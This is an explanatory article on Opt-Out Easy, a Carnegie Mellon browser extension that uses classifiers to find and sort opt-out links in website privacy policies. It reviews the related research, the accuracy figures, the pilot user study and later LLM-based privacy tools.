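# Opt-Out Easy: Norman Sadeh's work on extracting opt-out choices from privacy policies

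## Why opt-out choices are hard to find

Opt-Out Easy is a browser extension that lists, for whatever website a person is visiting, the links through which that site lets people refuse some uses of their data. Bannihatti Kumar, Iyengar and colleagues (2020), in *Finding a Choice in a Haystack*, presented it at the Web Conference in April 2020, together with the software that finds the links. The paper has twelve authors, from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Michigan, Stanford and Penn State. Vinayshekhar Bannihatti Kumar and Roger Iyengar share first authorship equally. The last author, Norman Sadeh, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and was the study's principal investigator, according to Penn State's *What if opting out of data collection were easy?*

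An opt-out is a choice that lets people refuse a use of their data that happens by default, such as marketing email or tracking by advertising networks. Websites often describe these choices in their privacy policies, the long legal documents in which companies explain what they do with personal data. Opt-Out Easy searches these policies for opt-outs on the visitor's behalf.

### Notice and choice

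The US approach to online privacy is called notice and choice. A company gives notice by publishing a privacy policy, and people then choose whether to use the site and whether to take up any further choices in the policy. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues note that this approach is widely seen as broken, since few people read the policies and those who try often struggle to understand them.

An opt-in rule requires a company to get permission before it uses someone's data, while an opt-out rule lets the company use the data until the person objects. Under an opt-out rule, the company can therefore use the data of someone who never found the choice, just as it can use the data of someone who saw it and decided not to opt out. This makes it very important that people can find the choice.

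Several rules require companies to offer opt-outs. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send commercial email without consent, but every message must explain how to stop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, gives companies ten business days to comply with a request. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks and other financial firms to let people refuse the sharing of their information with certain unaffiliated companies, according to an FTC guide. Californians can tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* page. In Europe, Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to object to the processing of their data, and a company must stop direct marketing as soon as someone objects to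 it, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*. The advertising industry also has its own codes, and two trade bodies, the Digital Advertising Alliance and the Network Advertising Initiative, run websites where people can opt out of targeted advertising by their members.

### What researchers found on the sites

In *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites* (2019), Habib, Zou and colleagues, including Sadeh, checked by hand what privacy choices websites offered visitors in the United States. Between April and October 2018 they examined 150 English-language sites: 50 at random from the 200 most popular in the world, 50 from ranks 201 to 5,000, and 50 from the rest of the top 10,000. On each site a researcher tried to open an account, checked the privacy policy and account settings, and recorded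 every choice about email, targeted advertising or data deletion, including where it was and how many clicks it took. Each site took 21 minutes on average.

Most sites did offer choices. The counts from Habib and colleagues also show where the choices were:

| Choice | Sites where it applied | Sites offering it | Sites describing it in the policy | Policies with a direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
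| Stop emails | 112 | 100 (89%) | 98 | 31 |
| Stop targeted advertising | 95 | 85 (89%) | 80 | 74 |
| Delete data | 150 | 111 (74%) | 108 | 27 |

The last column matters for software that searches for links. Nearly every policy with an advertising opt-out had a link to it that a program could find. For email and deletion, most companies gave written instructions, such as an address to contact, which a program that looks only at links would miss.

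Companies don't agree on what to call the section of a privacy policy that describes the reader's choices. The researchers counted the two- and three-word phrases in the headings of these sections, and no phrase appeared in more than 20 of the 147 policies. One site might put account deletion under "Your Rights", and another under a question about correcting personal information. A keyword search also fails when a site collapses its policy under headings that the reader has to open one by one. The passages about choices were also harder to read, averaging about 14 on a scale of US school grades, which is university level, compared with about 10 for the policies as a whole.

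Someone who finds the right passage may still not learn what the choice does. In more than 80% of the policies, companies left out something important. Only 39 of the 80 policies with an advertising opt-out made clear whether it would stop the tracking or just the display of targeted ads, and in 32 of those 39 it was just the ads. In 73 policies, companies didn't say whether the opt-out would apply to a person's other devices. Ninety of the 108 policies with a deletion option gave no deadline for deleting the data. The researchers also found 15 links that were dead or went to the wrong place, and 27% of the links to the two advertising bodies led to a home page, where visitors had to start looking for the opt-out tool.

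The study included no ordinary users, so it describes obstacles without showing how many people they stop from opting out. It cites a 2010 survey by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor in which many people did not know that advertising opt-outs existed, so the wording of the policy hardly mattered for them.

The law has changed considerably since 2018. In *Good Luck Opting Out*, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) count 21 US states whose privacy laws give people opt-out rights, all of which require clear notice and an easy process. Their report, published in May by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, suggests that many companies fall well short of those requirements. They separately worked through the opt-out process at 38 companies, including data brokers, social networks, AI developers and dating apps, and stopped just before the final click.

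At least 15 of the 38 companies had no clear link to an opt-out form on their home page, and at least 17 had no clear link in their privacy policy. At least 15 made people submit several forms. Epsilon, a data broker, required separate submissions for "do not sell" and "do not share" requests. Eleven or twelve companies (the report gives both figures) wanted people to log in first. On Whitepages, a site that sells personal profiles, people had to supply the web address of their profile to remove it, and some profile pages were behind a paywall.

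EPIC picked companies whose data could put people in physical danger, for instance from stalkers, so its counts don't represent the web in general. Google and Meta each appear twice in the 38, once for their social media and once for their AI models. EPIC also takes a side in the policy debate, since it wants legal limits on what companies may collect to replace notice and choice. Some of the 17 companies had no opt-out link in their policies, so a tool like Opt-Out Easy couldn't find one. Others had a link, but it was vaguely labeled or surrounded by other links, and software could help people find it. Kraczon and Sherman don't separate the two groups, so it's hard to tell how much such software would help.

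Some companies face enforcement for offering no opt-out at all. In November 2025, the mobile game company Jam City agreed to a $1.4 million settlement over allegations that it gave people no way to opt out of the sale of their data, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* page.

### Earlier attempts to find the choices by machine

Sadeh's group had been working on privacy policies for years before Opt-Out Easy. In August 2013, Carnegie Mellon University announced the Usable Privacy Policy Project, which Sadeh would lead with $3.75 million from the National Science Foundation over 42 months. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Leads NSF Project To Help People Understand Web Privacy Policies* (2013) recounts that earlier reformers met resistance when they tried to get websites to publish policies in a machine-readable language or abide by new rules. The new project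 would instead teach computers to pick out the parts of existing policies that people care about. The project presents it as an advantage that this works "without imposing new requirements on website operators", but it also limits the software to the information the policies contain.

Software of this kind learns from examples, so people had to annotate policies first. Law students at Fordham University did much of that work. By March 2016 the project had put more than 23,000 annotations online, covering 193 websites (Tkacik, 2016, *Website Sheds Light on Shortcomings of Privacy Policies*). The work on opt-outs used OPP-115, a collection of 115 annotated policies, as its training material. Many other researchers have since worked on similar problems, and *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) reviews 109 papers.

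Three numbers measure how well such a program does. For example, a policy might have 100 links, of which 10 are real opt-outs, and the program might flag 8 links and be right about 6 of them.

- Precision is the share of the flagged links that really are opt-outs: 6 out of 8, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the real opt-outs that the program finds: 6 out of 10, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

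F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard to get a high F1 by doing well on only one. A program that flagged all 100 links would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. Users will notice low precision because they'll click on useless links, which is annoying, but they can't tell from the screen when low recall has left choices hidden.

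The group addressed opt-outs in *Automatic extraction of opt-out choices from privacy policies* (Sathyendra, Schaub and colleagues, 2016), a paper for a November 2016 symposium. The paper defined a "choice instance" as a statement that gives users discretion over the collection, use, sharing or retention of their data. The group then narrowed the search to statements with an opt-out hyperlink and tested several classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new items into categories.

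A year later, Kanthashree Mysore Sathyendra was again the lead author of *Identifying the Provision of Choices in Privacy Policy Text* (Mysore Sathyendra, Wilson and colleagues, 2017), which split the job into two stages, first finding the sentences that offer an opt-out and then working out what kind each one is. The team first had to correct its data. The law students hadn't seen the hyperlinks when they marked up the policies, so they had missed some opt-outs, and some of the passages they marked included sentences that offered no choice. Only 251 sentences counted as opt-outs, few enough to check by hand, but the other 12,000 or so were too many. The team therefore trained a rough classifier on 70% of the sentences, ran it on the remaining 30%, checked every sentence where the classifier and the label disagreed, corrected the wrong labels, and repeated the process with a new random split.

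This corrects many mistakes, but only those where the classifier's output differed from the students' labels. If both missed an opt-out, it stayed in the data as an ordinary sentence, which would make the measured recall somewhat too high.

For the first stage, the team used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of a sentence and turns the sum into a probability. The features included single words and word pairs, the sentence's position in the policy, its grammatical structure, and phrases such as "unsubscribe". After training on 85 policies, the classifier reached a precision of 0.862 and a recall of 0.641 on the other 30, for an F1 of 0.735. The abstract gives 0.735 as a mean F1 for labelling common varieties of choice, but in the results it is the score of the first stage alone. Matching sentences against a list of opt-out phrases gave an F1 of only 0.554.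 This method found more of the real opt-outs, with a recall of 0.797, but more than half of the sentences it flagged were not opt-outs.

The second stage sorted opt-outs by who offers them and what they are for. It did very well on the two most common kinds, with an F1 of 0.940 for third-party advertising and 0.947 for a site's own marketing messages. The other kinds were too rare to score. The team had six examples of opt-outs from data sharing by the site itself, arguably the kind a privacy-minded visitor would most want to find.

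Mysore Sathyendra and colleagues also ran the first-stage classifier on 3,842 sentences with hyperlinks, from the policies of the 180 most popular websites. It flagged 124 sentences, and all of them were opt-outs, which is impressive precision. Recall on these policies is unknown, because the team checked only the flagged sentences, and they averaged less than one per site. On the OPP-115 test policies, where the team could measure recall, the classifier had missed more than a third of the opt-outs.

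The classifier's output was also hard to use in practice. It judged sentences, which can contain several links or none, so it did not yet produce a list of links to click on. The browser plug-in that would show people their choices was still future work in 2017. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues later built it, they looked for the links themselves.

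## How the software finds and sorts opt-out links

In their paper, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues use an example from a privacy page of the software company Salesforce: "If you wish to opt-out of interest-based advertising, click here". The word "here" linked to a preferences page run by TRUSTe, a privacy compliance company, but the word itself gives no clue to what the link does. The software has to find the page, match the link to the words around it, decide whether it is an opt-out, and work out what it lets people opt out of.

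### From a web page to a list of links

In the fall of 2018, the team started with the 500 most popular US websites, as ranked by Amazon's Alexa service. A program opened each home page in a real browser, to catch content that loads late as well, and then downloaded the pages linked from the home page. An existing classifier picked out likely privacy policies, and the researchers removed its mistakes by hand, which left 236 policies.

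Another tool then stripped out sidebars, ads and other clutter. Splitting the remaining text into sentences was hard because many policies use headings and lists with no punctuation at the end. If one line ends with "confidence" and the next begins with "You", the extracted text reads "confidenceYou", and an ordinary sentence splitter treats the two lines as one sentence. The team fixed this by putting a space at every line break and splitting each list item, paragraph and page division separately, including nested ones. They called the resulting pieces segments. Most are sentences, but some are headings or fragments.

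The sentence splitter works on plain text, so it would normally lose the links. To prevent this, the program first replaces each link's anchor text, meaning its visible, clickable words, with a unique code. After the split, it checks which segment contains the code. Every link therefore comes out as a triple:

- the segment text, here the whole sentence about interest-based advertising
- the URL, here the address of the TRUSTe page
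- the anchor text, here just "here"

The software uses fixed rules to flag a link as an opt-out if its URL belongs to one of a few common opt-out services, such as those of the Digital Advertising Alliance and the Network Advertising Initiative. A classifier decides whether each remaining link is an opt-out. The paper doesn't list every common service, so it's unclear whether the rules or the classifier would handle the Salesforce link. A second classifier then assigns each opt-out to a category, which for the Salesforce link should be targeted advertising.

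For the browser extension, the team ran the same steps on thousands more sites but didn't check by hand that the pages were privacy policies. The error rates below don't include mistakes in identifying those pages.

### Why the team looked only for links

The researchers had noticed that passages about opt-outs often contain a link. Looking only at links made the task much smaller than in 2017, when the group's classifier had to judge every sentence in a policy. It also produced output that people could click on.

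The software misses every opt-out without an ordinary link, including buttons that run a script and the written instructions that many companies give for stopping emails or deleting data. Habib and colleagues found that sites often present choices outside the privacy policy too, and a search of the policy won't find a switch that exists only in the account settings. The software also works only in English. The reported recall counts only links, so none of these limitations lowers it.

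Software can also recognise written opt-out instructions. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, trained a classifier with separate labels for opt-out links and for opt-outs that require contacting the company. It had an F1 of 0.877 on 40 examples of links and 0.873 on 29 examples of opt-outs that require contact. But a browser extension would need to do more with the second kind, such as drafting the email.

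### The labelled examples

The 236 policies contained 3,213 links, and 521 of these went to 11 common services. Eighty of the 521 led to the Privacy Shield website, which only gives information, so the team labelled them as not opt-outs. The other 441 were opt-outs, including 259 to the two advertising bodies. That left 2,692 links to label by hand.

One annotator labelled all of them, using a written manual and a tool that showed each link in its place on the page. Where the text was unclear, the annotator looked at the page behind the link. Two other people independently labelled a random 50, and the three reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

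κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of labels that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most links aren't opt-outs, so people who labelled at random in the right proportions would still agree often. If about 15% of the 50 links were opt-outs, chance agreement would be about 75%, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean the annotators agreed about 92% of the time. That's decent agreement, but the sample would contain only seven or eight opt-outs.

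The team then removed repeated segments and kept only one link per segment, treating any others as plain text. This left 2,016 triples, of which 297 (15%) were opt-outs. The collection is free to download for research and teaching, according to the Usable Privacy Policy Project's *Data and Tools* page.

The researchers split the data by policy, so that segments from one policy never appeared in both the training and the test data. They used 1,416 segments for training, 258 for validation, which means comparing different versions of the classifier, and 339 for the final test. (These add up to 2,013, three short of the total.)

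Labelling was the hardest part of the work, Sadeh told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), according to Chiavetta, in *Researchers' browser extension uses AI to unearth opt-out links*. "Nobody enjoys reading the text of privacy notices," Sadeh said. The team therefore tested whether a half-trained classifier could pick out the examples most worth labelling, a method called active learning. It measured the classifier's uncertainty about each example by its entropy:

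H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the classifier's estimated probability that the link is an opt-out. H reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5, where the classifier is most uncertain. At p = 0.9 the classifier is fairly confident, and H is only 0.47. Labeling a link with p = 0.5 should therefore improve the classifier more than labeling one with p = 0.9.

To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on 600 random examples, added four more, trained it again, and repeated this through the remaining 816. In one run they added examples at random, and in the other those with the highest entropy. Most of the classifiers trained on high-entropy examples did better than those trained on the same number of random ones. The labels already existed, so this saved no work on the 2020 data, but it suggests that a future project could need fewer labels.

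### Why the simplest classifier won

The team's main candidate was logistic regression, which the group had also used in 2017. Here the features are mainly the words and word pairs in a segment, and the classifier converts their weighted sum s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In the Salesforce sentence, the features would include "advertising" and the word pair "click here". Training sets the weights so that opt-out links in the training data get high probabilities and other links get low ones.

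The researchers compared this with two other methods. BERT is a neural language model from 2018 that represents each word according to its context, and fastText is a much lighter text classifier. They also tried logistic regression with different sets of features. Except for the last column, these results are for the validation data:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
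| Logistic regression, all features | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | – |
| Logistic regression, words and word pairs | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, anchor text only | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 | – |
| Logistic regression, URL only | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.41 | – |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 | – |
| fastText | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | – |

The words and word pairs around a link are far more useful for classifying it than its anchor text or URL, which perform poorly alone and add almost nothing to the surrounding text. Leaving the URL features out of the full model raised its F1 score from 0.88 to 0.91.

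BERT had the highest F1 in the table, but Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues chose logistic regression with words and word pairs because it needs less computing power, its decisions are easier to explain, and its precision was higher. The recall figures are consistent with a validation set of about 50 opt-outs. If so, logistic regression missed about six opt-outs and wrongly flagged about seven other links, while BERT missed one and wrongly flagged about ten.

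That looks like a good tradeoff, since missed links stay hidden from users. But the difference is only a handful of links, and the team didn't run BERT on the test set, where its lead might not have held.

The chosen model's design has two weaknesses. It uses only the words of the segment, so two links in the same sentence get the same score, as in "read our partner's policy or opt out" with a link on each half. The test couldn't reveal this problem because the team had kept only one link per segment. The model also scores each segment separately. If a policy explains a choice in one sentence and continues with "To do this, click here", the most useful words are outside the segment that contains the link.

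### Sorting the links into categories

To show people what each opt-out is for, the team assigned the 297 opt-outs to categories, with up to two per link, but they needed more examples. They ran the first classifier on 388 further policies from the 2,000 most popular US sites and found another 751 opt-outs. Finding that many by hand would have meant labelling 6.5 times as many links. The new examples include only opt-outs that the classifier could find, so those that are harder to detect are probably underrepresented.

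The second classifier is also a logistic regression. It uses single words and phrases of two or three words, and gives more weight to those that are frequent in a segment but rare elsewhere. BERT did about equally well in validation, so the team again chose logistic regression, which is faster.

| Category | Labelled examples | Validation F1 | Test F1 | BERT validation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, such as marketing email | 281 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
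| Targeted advertising | 394 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Cookies | 179 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Sharing with third parties | 112 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Analytics | 111 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Other | 157 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The classifier does best on the two categories with the most examples and much worse on third-party sharing. Categories like cookies, analytics and advertising also overlap, since one cookie can be used for both analytics and advertising. Putting a link in the wrong category does less harm than missing it, because the user still sees the link.

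### How accurate the software is on harder links

The paper's abstract reports a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.90 for what the researchers call the hybrid approach, which combines the rules with the first classifier. The team calculated these figures on the test data plus 74 links to the common services. The researchers had labelled those 74 links by their addresses, so a rule that checks the address is bound to get all of them right.

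The classifier alone had an F1 of 0.79 on the test data, down from 0.87 in validation. The test score is the better guide to performance on new policies, because Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used the validation results to choose the model, which tends to inflate those results. They call the two scores similar and expect about the same performance on new policies.

The paper doesn't break this score down into precision and recall. The following rough estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes that the rules made no errors:

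- If 15% of the 339 test segments were opt-outs, there were about 50. With the 74 easy links, that makes 124.
- A recall of 0.90 means that the software found 111.6 of these. The rules found 74, which leaves 37.6 for the classifier, or 75% of the 50 harder links.
- A precision of 0.93 means that the software flagged 120 links in total, so 8.4 flags were wrong. All of those came from the classifier, so about 82% of its own flags were right.

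Together these give an F1 of 0.78, close to the reported 0.79. The result doesn't depend much on the guess of 50 opt-outs. The classifier would have found 74% of them if there were 45, and 77% if there were 55.

So the software missed about a quarter of the opt-outs that no rule covered. People arguably need the most help with these, because the link to opt out of a company's own data sharing may appear only in that company's policy. The advertising bodies' opt-out pages are the same whichever site links to them, so someone who has found one doesn't need to find it again on the next site.

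The mix of links in the test probably also makes the software look a little better than it is. The team removed repeated segments and extra links from the hand-labelled data, but it calculated the figure of 74 easy links from the full count of about 440. Easy links made up roughly 60% of the opt-outs in the combined test, which may be more than their share in real policies.

Chiavetta reports that Sadeh described the extension as 93% accurate in identifying and recalling opt-out links. That number is the precision, the share of flagged links that really were opt-outs, though many readers would take it as the share of a site's opt-outs that the extension finds. The extension found 90% of the links in the combined test, about 75% of the harder ones, and none of the choices that had no link. Accuracy in the technical sense, the share of all links labelled correctly, would be a poor measure here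 because a program that never flagged anything would be 85% accurate on the hand-labelled data.

### Newer language models

General-purpose language models can now do this task without thousands of labelled examples. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*. In their prompt, they described what counts as an opt-out, listed typical phrases such as "do not sell", and told the model to answer "False" if there was any doubt.

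With no examples in the prompt, the model had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.94, for an F1 of 0.83. It flagged too many links despite the instruction to be cautious. The researchers then added a few examples to the prompt, deliberately including more real opt-outs. Precision rose to 0.88 and recall to 0.95, for an F1 of 0.91.

Sun, Zhou and Jiang compare this with the 2020 validation F1 scores of 0.88 for logistic regression and 0.90 for BERT, which makes the improvement look tiny. The 0.88 belongs to the version with all features, which the 2020 team didn't choose. The classifier the team chose scored 0.79 on the test data. If GPT-4o-mini's scores hold up, it did better than that classifier even without examples.

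When the researchers added examples, precision and recall both rose, but accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.93. That can't happen on a single test set, because fewer missed links and fewer false alarms mean fewer errors. The first set of figures fits data in which about 15% of the links are opt-outs, as in the 2020 collection, but the second fits only data with nearly 40%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the two tests used different data. A larger share of opt-outs raises precision even if the model is no better at telling links apart, so the score of 0.83 is easier to trust than the 0.91.

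No one seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 score for the same link-labelling task, but newer models have done well on related tasks. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally matched or beat six older tools for analysing privacy policies. None of the six was an opt-out finder, and the comparison used only ten policies.

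Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, used GPT-5.1 to analyse the policies of 10,000 websites. Their labels distinguish opt-outs by link, opt-outs by direct contact and privacy settings, so they cover much of what the 2020 software left out. In a blind check of 100 statements about people's choices and access rights, a human evaluator chose the same category as the model 80 times. A second evaluator, who didn't know which answers were the model's, preferred the model's answer in 17 of the 20 disagreements. The check used only statements the model had already extracted, so it doesn't measure recall.

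Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent result with a recall figure in *Privy*. They built a browser assistant that extracts people's privacy rights from a policy and how to use each one, whether by link, email or site menus. On 14 large websites, it had a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.813. Some of the rights it missed were ones people can't act on, such as the right not to face discrimination for using their other rights. The task is broader than finding opt-out links, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2020.

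## What Opt-Out Easy showed its users and how it was tested

The classifiers ran on the team's server, not in the user's browser. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues found that analysing a policy on the spot would cost too much and could take a minute or two, a long wait for someone who has just clicked an icon. They instead analysed the policies in advance and stored the results.

### From a click to a list of choices

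The extension works in four steps:

1. The server downloads the privacy policies of about 7,000 of the most popular US websites. The team planned to repeat this once a month.
2. The software finds the opt-out links, sorts them into categories and saves them in a database.
3. When a user clicks the extension's icon, the extension asks the server for the links belonging to the current website.
4. If the server has results for that site, the extension lists them. If it doesn't, the user can ask the team to add the site.

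Sadeh expected such requests to take about a week, according to Chiavetta. By then the person who asked may have no reason to return to the site, though later visitors benefit. Scans run in batches, so when a company changes its policy, the extension keeps showing the old links until the next scan.

Each link on the main screen has an icon and a heading for its category, such as analytics or targeted advertising. A small logo shows whether the choice comes from the website or from another company. Links turn from orange to blue once the user has opened them.

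The extension can't detect what happens on the page an opt-out link opens, so it has a "tell us what you did" link where users can record the result and get a reminder when they return to the site. A second screen covers all recently visited sites and has three tabs: choices the user hasn't acted on, links the user opened without opting out, and completed opt-outs. The third tab depends entirely on what users report, so it can't confirm that a company received or honored a request.

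The extension saves people from searching for opt-out choices, but they still have to fill in the form or change the setting on each site. Sun and colleagues built Privy, which also helps with those steps. It reads a policy when the user opens its side panel, so it doesn't depend on an earlier scan. It then offers a direct link, drafts an email or highlights the buttons to press. In their technical test, it completed 96.3% of privacy tasks in an average of 3.2 steps.

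A server that receives a request for every site could also build a record of people's browsing. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues log which websites people request links for, but they don't connect these logs to individual users. The record of a person's opt-outs stays on that person's computer.

The released version may work a little differently from the one in the paper. The team published it under the developer name cmulabs, and according to its Firefox add-on page, the icon turns orange when a site has choices. The extension must know this before the user clicks, so it either contacts the server earlier than the paper describes or keeps a list of sites in the browser. On the Chrome store page, cmulabs also declares that the extension handles "Location" data, but doesn't explain why. This may be because any request to a server reveals the user's internet address, which gives a rough location.

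### What the scan of popular sites found

The team also used the same database to count opt-out links on 7,000 websites. More than 3,600 of the sites (51%) had none and a little over 800 (11%) had exactly one, according to Penn State. Opt-Out Easy would therefore show its users an empty list on about half of these sites.

Penn State describes the 3,600 sites as containing "zero opt-out choices", which is too strong. The software found no opt-out links in their policies, but it misses some links and all written instructions. If it misclassified another page as a privacy policy, it would also usually count that page as having no opt-outs.

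Still, the figure of about half is plausible. When Habib and colleagues checked sites by hand, 49% had a direct link to an advertising opt-out in their policies. Most sites also offered at least one choice without a link. Many sites with an empty list therefore probably offer choices that the extension can't show.

More popular sites had more links:

| US popularity rank | Policies | Opt-out links | Links per policy |
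|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 194 | 669 | 3.43 |
| 200–1,000 | 702 | 1,751 | 2.49 |
| Beyond 1,000 | 7,848 | 9,640 | 1.22 |

These policies add up to 8,744, but the paper says the scan covered 6,885 policies. Its conclusion calls the 6,885 "websites" instead. Some sites have more than one policy, so 6,885 is probably the number of sites.

The hand-labelled policies give a rough check on the scan's counts. They came from the top 500 sites and averaged about 3.1 opt-out links each, which falls between the scan's figures for the two most popular groups, as expected.

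About half of all the sites had no opt-out links and more than a third had at least two, so the average of 1.22 doesn't describe a typical less popular site. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues suggest that the biggest sites have more opt-outs because they handle data in more complicated ways, face more scrutiny and can afford privacy staff. But more links don't necessarily give users more control, because several may lead to advertising services that cover many of the same companies.

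Advertising was by far the most common category. The paper puts its share at 60%, but that is a simple average of three groups of sites, and the group with the highest share has the fewest links. Weighting each group by its number of links, which the paper doesn't do, gives about 55%:

| Category | Global rank 1–200 | 200–1,000 | Beyond 1,000 | Simple average | Weighted by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
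| Targeted advertising | 69% | 57% | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| Cookies | 12% | 19% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| Communication | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sharing with third parties | 7% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Analytics | 1% | 7% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

The shares add up to about 100% without the "other" category, so the team seems to have left out links in that category. The category classifier makes mistakes, so differences of a few points don't mean much, but advertising's large lead is much more reliable.

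California's law on the sale of personal data took effect in January 2020, and the paper leaves counting the new "do not sell" links to future work. A year later, Siebel and Birrell checked the home pages of the 5,000 most popular sites for their study *The Impact of Visibility on the Right to Opt-out of Sale* (2022). They found a correctly labelled link on 34.2% of the top 500 and 21.7% of all 5,000. Opt-Out Easy reads only privacy policies, so it would show these links only if they also appear in the policy.

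### The pilot study

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot study with eight participants to find out whether the extension helps people. They recruited participants through flyers and social media, invited them to campus and gave each a $15 gift card. Four used the extension and four didn't. Seven of the eight had college degrees, and six described themselves as tech savvy.

The researchers first explained to all participants what an opt-out is and showed the extension group where to find the icon. Each person then did five tasks on a lab computer, using accounts with identical privacy settings. The instructions described a situation without using the word "opt-out". For the New York Times task, for example, participants heard that they had just received their tenth update email and wanted the emails to stop.

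The researchers counted a task as failed if it took more than 60 seconds, because they thought few people would spend longer than that in real life. They left out the fifth task, an advertising opt-out on the website of the clothing company Gap, because some of the links were broken and most people in both groups struggled. The other four tasks gave these results:

| Task | Average time without extension | Average time with extension | Successes without | Successes with |
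|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advertising | 85.5 s | 46.3 s | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Amazon, advertising | 142.5 s | 20.0 s | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon, email | 48.0 s | 48.5 s | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New York Times, email | 104.3 s | 68.8 s | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In total, people succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with the extension (87.5%) and 9 of 16 without it (56.25%). The biggest gain was on Amazon's advertising setting. On Amazon's email setting, the extension saved no time, though one more person finished within the time limit with it.

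With only four people in each group, one slow person can raise the average a lot. The four people without the extension spent 570 seconds in total on the Amazon advertising task. The two who succeeded took at most 120 seconds between them, so the other two must have averaged at least 225 seconds each.

The difference in success rates could also be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the extension had no effect. There were 9 failures in 32 attempts, and the chance that exactly k of them would fall in the extension group is:

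P(k) = C(16, k) × C(16, 9 − k) / C(32, 9)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The extension group had two failures, and the probabilities for k = 0, 1 and 2 add up to 0.057. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to about 0.11. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this value is below 0.05.

Even 0.11 is too favorable, because the test, which is not in the paper, treats the 32 attempts as independent. Each person made four of them, and someone who struggles with one website will often struggle with the next. A better test would compare the eight people. There are 70 ways to split them into two groups of four, so even if everyone with the extension had done better than everyone without it, the result would be 2/70, or about 0.03. The paper doesn't include each person's score, so readers can't run this test.

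Four of the participants had opted out of something on a website before, and three of those four were in the extension group. This could explain part of the difference between the two groups' results.

The choice of tasks is another weakness. Google and Amazon were familiar to most participants, and the four remaining tasks covered only two of the extension's categories. The Gap task may have been the best test of a tool that searches privacy policies. A participant without the extension complained that the opt-out there "was buried in the privacy policy" and not in the account settings. Dropping the task for both groups was reasonable, but it left the study with less evidence about the sites where people most need help.

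Participants liked the idea. On a scale from −2 to 2, the four who used the extension gave an average of 2 to the statement that its types of opt-outs were useful, 1 to its ease of use, and 0.75 to both the clarity of its text and their wish to use it in future. Everyone in the other group said they would like such a tool. One had said she wouldn't opt out in future, but changed her mind when the researchers described the extension, saying "if it took me 10-15 seconds, I would use it." Penn State reports that users "strongly agreed" the opt-outs were useful, but doesn't mention that there were four of them.

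Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues call the findings early and say they plan to confirm them in a larger study. No such study appears to have been published.

Siebel and Birrell ran a larger test of a related tool. They recruited 54 Californians, who installed one of two browser extensions and then browsed as usual. One extension only recorded what people did. The other also showed a banner whenever a site had a "do not sell" link, with a button that took people to the opt-out page. Nobody with the recording-only extension opted out. Of those who had the banner, 63.6% opted out on at least one site, and people in this group opted out on 18.8% of the sites that offered the choice.

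The paper reports 32 people in the banner group and 22 in the other, but no whole number of people out of 32 gives 63.6%. Fourteen out of 22 does, so the group sizes may be swapped. The difference between the groups is too large for this to matter.

Compared with the pilot, this is much better evidence that people will use opt-outs they can see. But the banner appeared automatically, while Opt-Out Easy shows its list only to people who click the icon. Its users have to remember that it's there, so the effect would probably be smaller.

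### What happened after people clicked

Many people in the pilot found the right link and still had trouble opting out. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues saw this on the opt-out pages of the two advertising trade bodies, where visitors had to select the tracking companies they wanted to opt out from, often from a long list. Some companies were marked "temporarily unavailable", so people would have to try again later, perhaps several times. The process was also very slow, and some participants gave up while watching the progress bar.

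About a third of the opt-outs in the hand-labelled policies led to these pages. Even a tool that finds such links perfectly will send many people to a page where they give up.

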